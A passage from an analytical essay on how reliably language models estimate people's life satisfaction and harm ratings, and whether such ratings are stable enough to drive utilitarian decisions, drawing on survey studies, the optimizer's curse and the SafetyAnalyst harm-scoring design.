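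Two rough calculations help to interpret these errors. Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues report in the study's preprint, *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025), that people's answers had a standard deviation of 2.28. If the answers followed a bell curve, predicting the average score of 7 for everyone would give an average error of about 1.8, so Gemma did no better than a constant guess. If the question's retest reliability was 0.67, even someone who knew each person's true satisfaction would miss the recorded answers by about 1 point on average. GPT-4o mini and Llama therefore captured some, but well under half, of what was predictable.

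Gemma's average estimate was 6.0, one point below people's average, so a constant shift explains part of its error. The prompts may also have added to the errors, because they asked for a score from 0 to 10 while the survey's scale runs from 1 to 10. A 7 on the survey's scale is equivalent to 6.7 on the prompts' scale.

All the methods made their largest errors for the least satisfied people, those who answered 4 or lower, and this pattern was strongest for the language models. These are often the people a policy is meant to help.

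### Whose lives the models misjudged

After accounting for individual circumstances such as income and health, GPT-4o mini and Llama made their smallest errors in the Netherlands and their largest in Ethiopia. Claude did best in Malaysia and worst in Ethiopia. Gemma did best in Iraq and worst in Mexico. This is consistent with its scores being too low, because Iraqis reported unusually low satisfaction and Mexicans unusually high. The part of the errors that individual circumstances could explain was larger in countries with lower incomes and less internet access. Pataranutaporn and colleagues attribute this to training text that comes mostly from richer countries.

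The models also underestimated the differences between countries. With individual circumstances held equal, satisfaction ranged from 2.1 points below the American level to 1.0 above it. The models' estimates mostly stayed within half a point of the American level, and Llama's within 0.2. Each national figure comes from about 1,000 people, so chance can't explain much of the difference.

To see which facts the models relied on, the researchers calculated how strongly each survey answer was associated with people's reported satisfaction and with the models' estimates, holding the other answers fixed.

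| Factor | Weight in the models' estimates, compared with people's own answers |
|---|---|
| Feeling free to shape one's life | Too low |
| Income | Too low |
| Education | Too high, except for Claude |
| Considering democracy important | Too high |
| Unemployment | Right direction, but too high |
| Poor health | Right direction, but too high |

A model that made the same errors in the swimming pool case would overrate how much the repair job helps Daniel, who is unemployed. Satisfaction rose more steeply with income in less developed countries than in developed ones, but the models predicted nearly the same slope in both. A utilitarian who used such a model to decide where to give money could therefore underrate how much the money would help people in poorer countries.

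Newer models may not undervalue income. Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, tested six of them on 93,901 people from the same survey. People's satisfaction rose by 0.22 points for each step up a ten-step income ladder, while the models' estimates rose by 0.24 to 0.28. This doesn't directly conflict with the earlier result, because the newer figures don't hold other circumstances fixed. Richer people also tend to have more education and better jobs, so if a model gives education and jobs too much weight, its estimates will rise steeply with income even if it gives income itself too little.

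### An experiment with unicorns and dinosaurs

Pataranutaporn and colleagues suspected that the models judged circumstances by how similar their descriptions sounded. They tested this in a pre-registered experiment, recording the plan before analysing the data. A model wrote fake research papers about invented circumstances. In one version, the papers claimed that listening to unicorn voices raised life satisfaction and that having a dinosaur companion lowered it.

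The researchers then wrote five statements whose meanings lay between these two, such as hearing messages from mythical beings and keeping a dragon as a pet. They gave the models the fake papers, added one of the seven statements to a person's profile and asked for a satisfaction score. The papers covered only the two end statements, so a model that applied only their claims would not change its scores for the five in between.

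GPT-4o mini, Gemma and Llama changed their scores gradually across all seven statements. This trend reversed when the papers made the opposite claims and disappeared when they were about unrelated inventions. Claude's scores moved in the same direction as the other models' scores, but too little to distinguish from chance.

In the experiment, three of the models extended a claim to similar-sounding circumstances, but this wasn't necessarily a mistake. A person who believed that unicorn voices make people happier might reasonably expect the same of messages from other mythical beings, and no people took the test for comparison. Pataranutaporn and colleagues argue that the same tendency explains why models overrate education, which public discussion often links with success. Their explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

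### From levels to changes

The survey study is about how satisfied people are, whereas a wellbeing rating estimates how much an action would change their satisfaction. A model can estimate that change correctly even if it misjudges how satisfied someone is. Suppose it puts Amina's satisfaction at 8 with the pool open and 7.5 with it closed, and she would report 6.5 and 6. Both of the model's figures are 1.5 points too high, but the loss of 0.5 is correct.

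This works only if the two errors are nearly equal. If each has a standard deviation σ and their correlation is *r*, the error in the change has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma\sqrt{2(1-r)}$$

An average error of 1.57 points corresponds to a σ of about 2. Even if *r* is 0.9, the error in the change has a standard deviation of 0.9 points, almost twice Amina's loss. Many actions change life satisfaction by less than a point, so the errors must cancel almost perfectly for a model to estimate those changes reliably.

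Changes are also harder to predict because differences between people don't show what an action causes. Married people may be more satisfied than single people partly because satisfied people are more likely to marry. A model that has learned this difference could predict both groups' satisfaction well and still overestimate how much getting married would raise someone's satisfaction. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) found a similar problem in social science experiments, where how realistic a model's simulated answers looked was only weakly related to how accurately it estimated an intervention's effect. Making the answers more realistic could make those estimates worse.

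Powdthavee came closest to testing a change in life satisfaction. Claude Sonnet 5 rated 2,000 profiles at each of the ten steps of the income ladder, with everything else in the profile fixed. Each step up raised the predicted satisfaction by 0.15 points on average. Nobody changed the real people's incomes, so there is no correct answer to compare this with. The scores were whole numbers, so a one-step rise must usually have left a person's score unchanged, and an effect of 0.15 can be detected in an average over 2,000 people but not in a single pair of scores.

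### How far people differ from one another

Even a perfect model could not match everyone's ratings with a single score, because people disagree. In *PluriHarms*, Americans rated the harm of chatbot requests from 0 to 100, with a question about the weather as the example for 0 and one about trafficking children as the example for 100. They still disagreed widely about requests of intermediate to high harm, such as a question about which objects academic studies most often record in cases of self-harm.

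The raters' demographic and psychological traits together explained only about 2 percent of the variation in ratings, or 7 percent when the analysis included combinations of traits. People who had experienced more abuse online tended to give higher ratings, and more educated people tended to give lower ones. The raters were onlookers, and the study doesn't show how victims of such harm would rate it.

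The four raters in *DisaBench* were closer to the harm because they had experience of disability themselves. Their median ratings ranged from 2 to 4 on a five-point scale, but they ranked the categories of harm almost identically. Each rater gave the highest ratings to the categories closest to their own disability, though this must have had little effect on the order because the rankings were so similar.

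When pairs of raters judged whether chatbots' answers were harmful, they agreed fairly well about physical danger and stereotypes but hardly at all about pity (a kappa of 0.09). A fifth person, an expert in testing AI systems who had no experience of disability, settled their disagreements and noticed fewer of the subtle harms. The evidence is weak because it comes from one person, but it fits the worry that outsiders miss harms that the people affected would recognise.

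The gap between medians of 2 and 4 has two possible explanations, and a utilitarian would have to treat them differently. If one rater finds the same harms worse, the higher scores should count for more. If both find them equally bad but one uses bigger numbers, counting the raw scores gives that person too much influence. Subtracting each person's average would remove the difference in how they use the scale, but also any real difference in how much they suffer.

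The clerk could partly separate the two explanations by asking Amina and Daniel to rate the same few events happening to a stranger, such as breaking an arm. If Daniel's numbers are twice as large as Amina's there too, he probably uses the scale differently, though he might instead think a broken arm is worse than she does.

### What an average hides

Suppose a company wants to move its office to a distant city, and a model rates the move +2 for a typical employee. Suppose also that +2 is the correct average, because half of all people would gain 6 points and half would lose 2. If the company's 100 employees are a fair sample of people in general, the total effect is +200, and a utilitarian who knows only the average gets the right answer.

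The people affected by a decision are rarely a fair sample. If a share *p* of the employees would gain, the average effect is

$$6p - 2(1-p) = 8p - 2$$

The average effect is positive only when more than a quarter of the staff gain. If most of them have children at local schools or care for elderly parents, perhaps only 20 percent would gain. The average would then be -0.4 and the total for all 100 staff -40, but using the model's rating of +2 as the average would still give a total of +200.

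The average also obscures better options. In the fair sample, letting each employee choose whether to move would produce 50 gains of 6 and no losses, for a total of +300. Among the staff with more ties to the area, it would turn a total loss of 40 into a total gain of 120. A model that rated all 100 employees +2 would give the company no reason to consider offering that choice.

Language models tend to underestimate how much people's answers differ. In Powdthavee's study, the spread of the models' estimates within income groups was 24 percent (Gemini 3.8 Flash) to 60 percent (GPT-5.6 Luna) smaller than the spread of people's own answers. Some of this is unavoidable, because predictions can't reflect what a person's profile leaves out. If the best predictions a profile allows correlate with people's answers at 0.6, they will vary only 60 percent as much as the answers do. Powdthavee's two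 statistical models also gave too narrow a spread.

The models were fairly good at identifying the groups in which people differ most. People on the lowest income step differed from one another 45 percent more than people in an average income group, and the figure for Claude Sonnet 5's estimates was 58 percent. A model might therefore help the clerk decide which residents to consult individually, even if its estimates for them are poor.

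### Telling the model more about the person

A natural remedy is to give the model more facts about each person. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested how much this helps, using "digital twins", models prompted with a real person's earlier answers. The twins and the people they were based on answered the same new questions, covering 164 outcomes on subjects from politics to shopping. The study measured accuracy as one minus the average gap between the two answers, as a share of the scale.

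| What the model knew | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Over 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

On a scale from -10 to +10, the 500 answers would reduce the average error only from 5.3 points to 5.0. They helped more in predicting how people differed from one another, but the correlation was still weak, at 0.197. Twins given all the answers were not significantly more accurate than twins given only the demographic facts. Peng and colleagues take this as a sign that the twins relied mostly on stereotypes about groups. A model told that Amina is 71 may likewise assume that she is frail and lonely. Leaving out a sensitive fact doesn't always help, because a model can infer it. When Powdthavee removed income from the profiles,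 Claude's estimates still varied more among poorer people, almost exactly as before.

Giving a model facts about a whole group can correct one error and cause others. Claude 3.5 Haiku overestimated satisfaction in Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe, so Pataranutaporn and colleagues told it that people in sub-Saharan Africa tend to report lower satisfaction. This substantially reduced its errors there but did not eliminate them, and it also changed the model's estimates for Latin America and other regions. Nor does a fact about the region help the model distinguish satisfied Kenyans from dissatisfied ones.

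A person's earlier answers to the same kind of question help much more. In *PluriHarms*, GPT-4.1's predictions of people's harm ratings were off by 26 points out of 100 without any information about them. The error fell to 20 points with the person's own ratings of 100 other requests, but only to 25 with the group's average ratings instead. Some of the gain probably comes from learning how each person uses the scale, which helps predict their ratings but doesn't show how much they suffer.

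For the pool closure, the most useful additions are probably specific facts, such as what Amina gets from swimming and what she would do instead. The clerk would have to learn these facts from Amina, and could ask for her own rating in the same conversation.

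## Whether the ratings are stable enough for a utilitarian calculation

If the clerk can't ask Amina and Daniel, the council may have only a model's ratings to use. Errors in those ratings affect a utilitarian decision only if they change which action has the highest total.

### The sceptical argument

A sceptic can argue that they often will:

1. A utilitarian chooses the action with the highest total, so the choice depends on the margin between the two best totals.
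2. Changes that have nothing to do with wellbeing, such as a new wording, shift a model's ratings.
3. When two actions are close, the shift can be larger than the margin.
4. In close cases, therefore, something irrelevant to wellbeing can determine what the utilitarian chooses.

Under act utilitarianism, the right action is the one that produces the most wellbeing, so a choice between two actions depends on the difference between their ratings. A shift in the ratings changes that difference only if it affects the two actions unequally, so evidence that ratings shift does not by itself show that choices change.

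There is strong evidence that irrelevant changes shift ratings, but it comes from related tasks, and the size of the shift depends on the model. Adding a feeling to a description moved Qwen3 8B's acceptability ratings by the equivalent of about 4 points on a scale from -10 to +10, and GPT-5.1's by less than 1. These shifts can easily differ between the actions being compared, since an emotional word or a mention of losses usually appears in the description of only one.

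Whether a shift exceeds the margin depends on how much better one action is for each person. A council may have to choose between actions that differ by a few tenths of a point per resident, and shifts of that size are common. The argument therefore holds when the actions are close, but it doesn't show how often that happens, or that the ratings fail when one action is much better.

### How random and systematic errors change the choice

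Suppose actions A and B affect the same five people. A's true total is 6 and B's is 4, and each rating has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. The difference between the totals depends on ten ratings. The variances of independent errors add, so the difference has a variance of 10 and a standard deviation of 3.16. The model picks B by mistake when the error cancels A's lead of 2 points, which is 0.63 standard deviations. If the errors follow a bell curve, this happens in 26 percent of runs. Averaging ten runs reduces the standard deviation to 1, so a mistake requires an error of at least two standard deviations, which happens about 2 percent of the time.

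In general, let *M* be the true margin, *n* the number of people, σ the standard deviation of a single rating and *k* the number of runs averaged. Let δ be the systematic shift in each rating of A, and Φ(*x*) the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. Then

$$P(\text{wrong}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{M + n\delta}{\sqrt{2n\sigma^2/k}}\right)$$

If the wording of A's description lowers each of its five ratings by 0.6, A's expected total falls from 6 to 3, one point below B's.

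| Runs averaged | Wrong choice, no shift | True total of the chosen action, on average | Wrong choice, with shift | True total of the chosen action, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 5.5 | 62% | 4.8 |
| 10 | 2% | 6.0 | 84% | 4.3 |
| 100 | under 0.1% | 6.0 | over 99% | 4.0 |

With the shift, averaging makes the decision worse because it reduces the random error that sometimes cancels the shift in a single run. Choosing by coin toss would give an average true total of 5.0, which is better than using any number of shifted runs.

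In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found the same effect in real data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. He had three models judge 4,676 of these contests, each with five wordings of the instructions. He calculated ordinary 95 percent confidence intervals from one model and one wording, and checked how often they contained the average over all 15 combinations. The intervals did reasonably well with 100 contests, but with 2,000 they contained the average only 78 percent of the time. The extra data narrowed them around an estimate that was shifted by the choice of model and wording.

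Systematic error matters more when an action affects many people. If A is better by 0.4 points for each of 500 people, its true margin is 200, while the random errors in the difference have a standard deviation of only 32. With random error alone, a single run would almost always give the correct choice. But a systematic shift of 0.6 points per person takes 300 points off A's total and reverses the choice, as it did for five people.

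Mistakes in close cases do little harm when few people are affected. Random error aside, a shift in the ratings can reverse the choice only if it is larger than the true difference between the actions, so the loss can't exceed the total shift. A shift of 0.6 points per person adds up to 3 points for five people but 300 for 500, and the same shift may recur in many decisions. For example, a model that underrates loneliness would repeatedly favour actions that harm lonely people.

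### Why the winning total is too high

Random error also makes the chosen action look better than it is. In the example without a shift, the higher of the two totals from a single run averages 6.5, but the chosen action's true value averages only 5.5. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that this happens even when every estimate is correct on average, because an action is more likely to come first if its error is positive.

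If three actions all have a true value of 0 and their estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will be 0.85 on average. For 30 such actions, *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* reports an average overestimate of about two standard deviations. One run's total for five people has a standard deviation of 2.24, so the highest-rated of 30 equally good actions would seem about 4.5 points better than it is.

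The overestimate shrinks as the true values move apart. The table uses figures from Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) for three options with equally spaced true values. The gap between neighboring values and the overestimate are both in standard deviations of the error. The original paper gave an overestimate of only 0.22 for a gap of 1.

| Gap between neighbouring options | Average overestimate of the winner | Chance of choosing the best option |
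|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The usual correction is to shrink each estimate towards a prior, meaning the value one would have expected before seeing the estimate. If *V* is the estimate, μ the prior value, σ_e the standard deviation of the error and σ_t the standard deviation of the true values of similar actions, the corrected value is

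$$\hat{v} = \alpha V + (1-\alpha)\mu, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{1 + \sigma_e^2/\sigma_t^2}$$

Suppose similar actions have true totals that average 0 with a standard deviation of 4. A model gives a familiar action, such as longer opening hours, a total of 6 with an error of 2, and an unfamiliar one a total of 8 with an error of 4. The corrected total is 4.8 for the familiar action (α = 0.8) and 4.0 for the unfamiliar one (α = 0.5), so the familiar action now ranks higher.

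In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated the same problem with 30 imaginary charities. All were equally effective on average, but the estimates for half of them had errors four times as large as those for the other half. Choosing the highest estimate meant choosing one of these uncertain charities 93 percent of the time. Choosing the highest estimate among the well-evidenced charities saved nearly twice as many lives, and choosing the highest estimate after shrinkage saved even more.

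If every action has the same prior and the same error, shrinkage doesn't change their order. Shrinkage still matters when the council compares the top-rated action with something the model hasn't rated, such as the action's cost.

Nobody observes the true values, so both standard deviations are hard to estimate. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, a 2025 paper on experiments, warns that such corrections are sensitive to the choice of prior. titotal notes that errors shared across the estimates make the overestimate smaller, so a correction that assumes independent errors is too large.

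With language models, someone who estimates the error from identical reruns at temperature zero may find almost none. Then α is close to 1 and the correction has almost no effect, although a different wording or model might give a very different total.

### Replies to the sceptic

People's estimates are noisy too. When people answer the same question about their life satisfaction twice, a few weeks apart, their answers correlate at only about 0.67. People also favour inaction when they judge moral dilemmas. If the sceptic's standard rules out models, it may also rule out human raters.

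Messing compared the noise in human votes and model judgments on Chatbot Arena. He calculated how much a developer could raise a chatbot's score by secretly testing 27 equally good versions and publishing only the highest-scoring one, a gain that grows with the noise. With a typical number of votes, he projected a gain of 10 points under human voting, 41 with one model and one wording, and 7 with three models and five wordings. Judgments from a single model and wording may therefore be much noisier than human votes, but averaging across several models and wordings may make them steadier than human votes.

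But steady ratings can still be inaccurate. To support this reply, researchers would need to show that models' ratings come at least as close as those of human onlookers to what the affected people report. They would also need to consider that a hundred councils using the same model would all inherit its errors, whereas a hundred clerks would probably err in more varied ways.

Another reply is that most choices aren't close. Messing also studied AILuminate, a benchmark of chatbot safety, where 94 percent of the answers were unambiguously safe and the disagreement was concentrated in the rest. If most decisions about wellbeing are as clear as those answers, instability in the ratings will seldom matter.

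People tend to turn to a calculation when the answer isn't obvious, so the options in the cases that reach the model are probably closer than average. To find out how often the margin between options exceeds the total error, researchers would need to measure both for a list of real decisions. If the margins follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation four times that of the error, about 20 percent of them will be smaller in size than one standard deviation of the error. The share rises to 68 percent if the two standard deviations are equal.

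A ranking is enough when an action affects only one person, or when one action is at least as good as the alternatives for everybody. If the minibus helps each resident more than the library does, it has the higher total on any scale that preserves each resident's ranking. The clerk would then only need evidence that each ranking stays the same when the wording or the order of presentation changes.

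When some people gain and others lose, the distances between ratings matter, as the earlier example of changing each 4 to a 3 showed. Asking the model to rank whole actions avoids numerical ratings, but the model then has to weigh one person's loss against another's gain, and nobody can check how much weight it gives each.

The most practical reply is that an imperfect estimate may be better than none. In the example, one run without the shift gives an average true total of 5.5, half a point better than tossing a coin. The same run with the shift gives 4.8, which is worse than tossing a coin, so whether the reply holds depends on how large the uneven errors are.

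A coin flip is also a weak baseline, because the council could instead ask residents or copy a policy that worked elsewhere. The best evidence would come from past decisions whose effects the people involved later reported. Researchers could check whether adding up a model's ratings would have led to better choices than the ones people made.

### A working design: SafetyAnalyst

*SafetyAnalyst* (Li, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) presents a system whose method resembles a utilitarian calculation. The system classifies a request to a chatbot as harmful or not by estimating what would happen if the chatbot complied.

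A language model first lists the stakeholders, meaning everyone the answer might affect. For each stakeholder, it lists actions that might harm or benefit them, and the possible effects of each action. It then rates each effect's likelihood (low, medium or high) and extent (minor, significant, substantial or major), and labels whether the effect is immediate. In the paper's example, a user asks for a text on why businesses should not hire homeless people. The possible harms include discrimination against homeless people, and the possible benefits include teaching the user about harmful stereotypes.

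A separate formula adds up the effects to give a harmfulness score *H*:

$$H = \sum_{\text{stakeholders}} \sum_{\text{actions}} \sum_{\text{effects}} \gamma\, W_{\text{action}}\, W_{\text{likelihood}}\, W_{\text{extent}}\, W_{\text{immediacy}}$$

The *W*s are weights, γ discounts benefits and delayed effects, and the formula subtracts benefits. The team fitted its 28 parameters to 500 labeled requests, half harmful and half benign. To reduce the computation needed to run the system, they used lists from five large models to train two small ones, one for harms and one for benefits.

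On six public tests, SafetyAnalyst had an average F1 score of 81.2. F1 combines the share of flagged requests that are harmful with the share of harmful requests that the system flags, and 100 is perfect. The best competing moderation system scored 71.7, but GPT-4, which judged each request directly, scored 81.6. Adding up the effects didn't make SafetyAnalyst's verdicts more accurate than GPT-4's. SafetyAnalyst's main advantage is that anyone can inspect its list of effects and change the weights.

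A model's explanation of a choice may not show how it decided. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, gave models 640 dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save. The models tended to appeal to duties and fairness when they reasoned before choosing, but appealed more to good consequences when they explained a choice they had already made. So if a model chooses an action and then justifies it by total wellbeing, it may not have estimated that total when it chose.

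SafetyAnalyst's fitted weights are far from utilitarian. A benefit counts for 7.59 percent as much as a comparable harm, so it takes about 13 benefits to offset one harm. Unlikely effects count for almost nothing, however severe, and so do minor harms, while "significant" and "major" harms count equally. The weights reproduce the labels on the 500 requests, but those labels don't measure anyone's wellbeing. Li, Pyatkin and colleagues suggest that the labels may have neglected benefits, and they stress that simply summing harms and benefits won't be enough for safe decisions.

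The results provide little evidence about stability. The team fitted separate weights to the lists from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 70B and the small models, and the resulting F1 scores on 300 further requests were fairly similar, from 87.7 to 91.8. Each model's lists therefore contain enough information to predict the labels, but the models may still give different totals, because fitting separate weights can hide differences between them.

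Such differences are likely, because a sum depends on how many effects a model lists. The large models listed an average of 3 to 10 actions per stakeholder and 3 to 7 effects per action, depending on the model and the type of request. For ten stakeholders, this could mean from 90 to 700 effects. A model that splits one harm into three similar ones can triple that harm's contribution to the total. A yes-or-no verdict can stay the same despite this if the harm is obvious, but a comparison between two actions with similar totals may change. Anyone using this design to compare actions would first need to regenerate each list several times and measure how much the difference between the totals varied.

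### A test before use

The clerk can run such a test for any decision. The most important measurement is the difference between the two actions' ratings, because shifts that affect both equally cancel out.

Suppose the clerk uses three models, five wordings, two orders of the people's names and two numeric scales, and runs every combination three times. This gives 180 margins. The clerk converts them to a common scale and averages them. If σ²_model is the variance of the margin between models, and likewise for the other factors, the variance of this average is approximately

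$$s^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{model}}}{3} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{wording}}}{5} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{order}}}{2} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{scale}}}{2} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{180}$$

where *s* is the combined spread. A full analysis adds terms for combinations of factors, such as a wording that affects only one of the models.

Suppose the average margin is 3 points, and the standard deviations are 2 for model, 1.5 for wording, 0.5 for order, 1 for scale and 3 for identical runs. Then *s* is 1.57. Treating the 180 margins as independent reruns of one prompt would give an error of only about 0.2. Running each combination once instead of three times would cut the cost by two thirds and raise *s* only to 1.60. The repeats are still needed at first because, as *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out, a design's noise can't be measured from a single run.

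To estimate the variance due to wording, the clerk averages the margins for each wording and measures how much the five averages differ. Some of that difference is random variation between runs and has to be subtracted. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) show why by labelling identical prompts as different wordings, so that the true effect of wording was zero. The uncorrected measure was 0.041, while the corrected one was -0.005. In another comparison, the correction reversed which of two models seemed more sensitive to wording.

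A stability test should use the same temperature as the real decision. When Feng and colleagues lowered Qwen3.6 27B's temperature from one to zero, disagreement between identical runs almost vanished, but the effect of wording became nearly five times as large. At temperature zero, a wording that slightly favours one answer produces that answer every time. The model was choosing between two answers, so numeric ratings might behave differently.

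Studies suggest that the choice of model will often affect ratings most. In Messing's analysis of AILuminate, differences between three models' average ratings made up 43.8 percent of the variance in the benchmark's overall score, while wording by itself contributed less than 0.5 percent. *CyclicJudge* (2026) attributes over 94 percent of the variance on one benchmark to such differences. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) found that the model explained about seven times as much variance as the prompting strategy. However, the effect of a strategy differed between models, and on maths questions this variation explained more variance than the model by itself.

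These figures mostly reflect how harshly each model rates, which cancels out of the margin. Disagreement between models about particular items doesn't cancel, and it accounted for a further 16.7 percent in Messing's data. His percentages are also for an average over 141 items, which removes most of the noise between runs. That noise would matter more in a single decision.

A faulty paraphrase could spoil the test. In another of Messing's experiments, one version of the prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter. He excluded that version, but including it would have raised wording's share of the variance from 2.7 to about 70 percent. Using only three models to estimate how much models vary could also spoil the test, because the true standard deviation could plausibly be anything from half the estimate to six times as large. The clerk should therefore try the procedure on about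 20 earlier decisions, using more models if possible, and combine the results.

The simplest rule is to act on the ratings only if the margin exceeds *s*, and otherwise to abstain or refer the case to people. This rule is fairly lenient. If the errors follow a bell curve and there is no other information, the higher-rated action has a 16 percent chance of being the worse one when the margin equals *s*. The chance falls to 10 percent at 1.28 times *s* and to 2.5 percent at 1.96 times *s*, the multiple that *Ask Which, Not How Good* uses for the smallest difference worth reporting. In the example, the margin of 3 exceeds *s* but is just short of 1.96 times *s*, which is 3.1.

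The right multiple depends on how bad a referral is compared with a wrong decision. If consulting residents is a tenth as bad as a wrong decision, the clerk should refer every case with more than a 10 percent chance of error. Feng and colleagues combined four answers from Qwen and abstained when there was no clear winner. Lowering the temperature reduced wrong decisions by 12.8 percentage points, but increased abstentions by 14.7 points and slightly reduced correct decisions. The change was clearly worthwhile only if an abstention was less than about a sixth as bad as a wrong decision.

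Abstaining also affects wellbeing. If the council postpones its decision, the pool stays open and keeps leaking, so the clerk should include waiting among the actions to rate.

The test can't detect errors that every model and wording share. The clerk can look for them by comparing the ratings with reports from people affected by similar decisions. If the ratings differed from those reports by varying amounts, the required margin should be larger.

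The swimming pool's margin of 0.6 fails even the lenient rule. If each rating has a random error of 1 point, the margin from a single run has an error of about 1.0. Averaging ten runs would cut this to 0.3. But if rewording shifts each rating by about 1.4 points, as Huang's acceptability ratings suggest it might, the margin averaged over five wordings still has an error of 0.6, not counting any disagreement between models.

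The clerk should therefore refer the decision to people, starting with Amina and Daniel. The clerk should also call the contractor, because closing the pool has the higher total if the chance of hiring Daniel is above 60 percent instead of 50.
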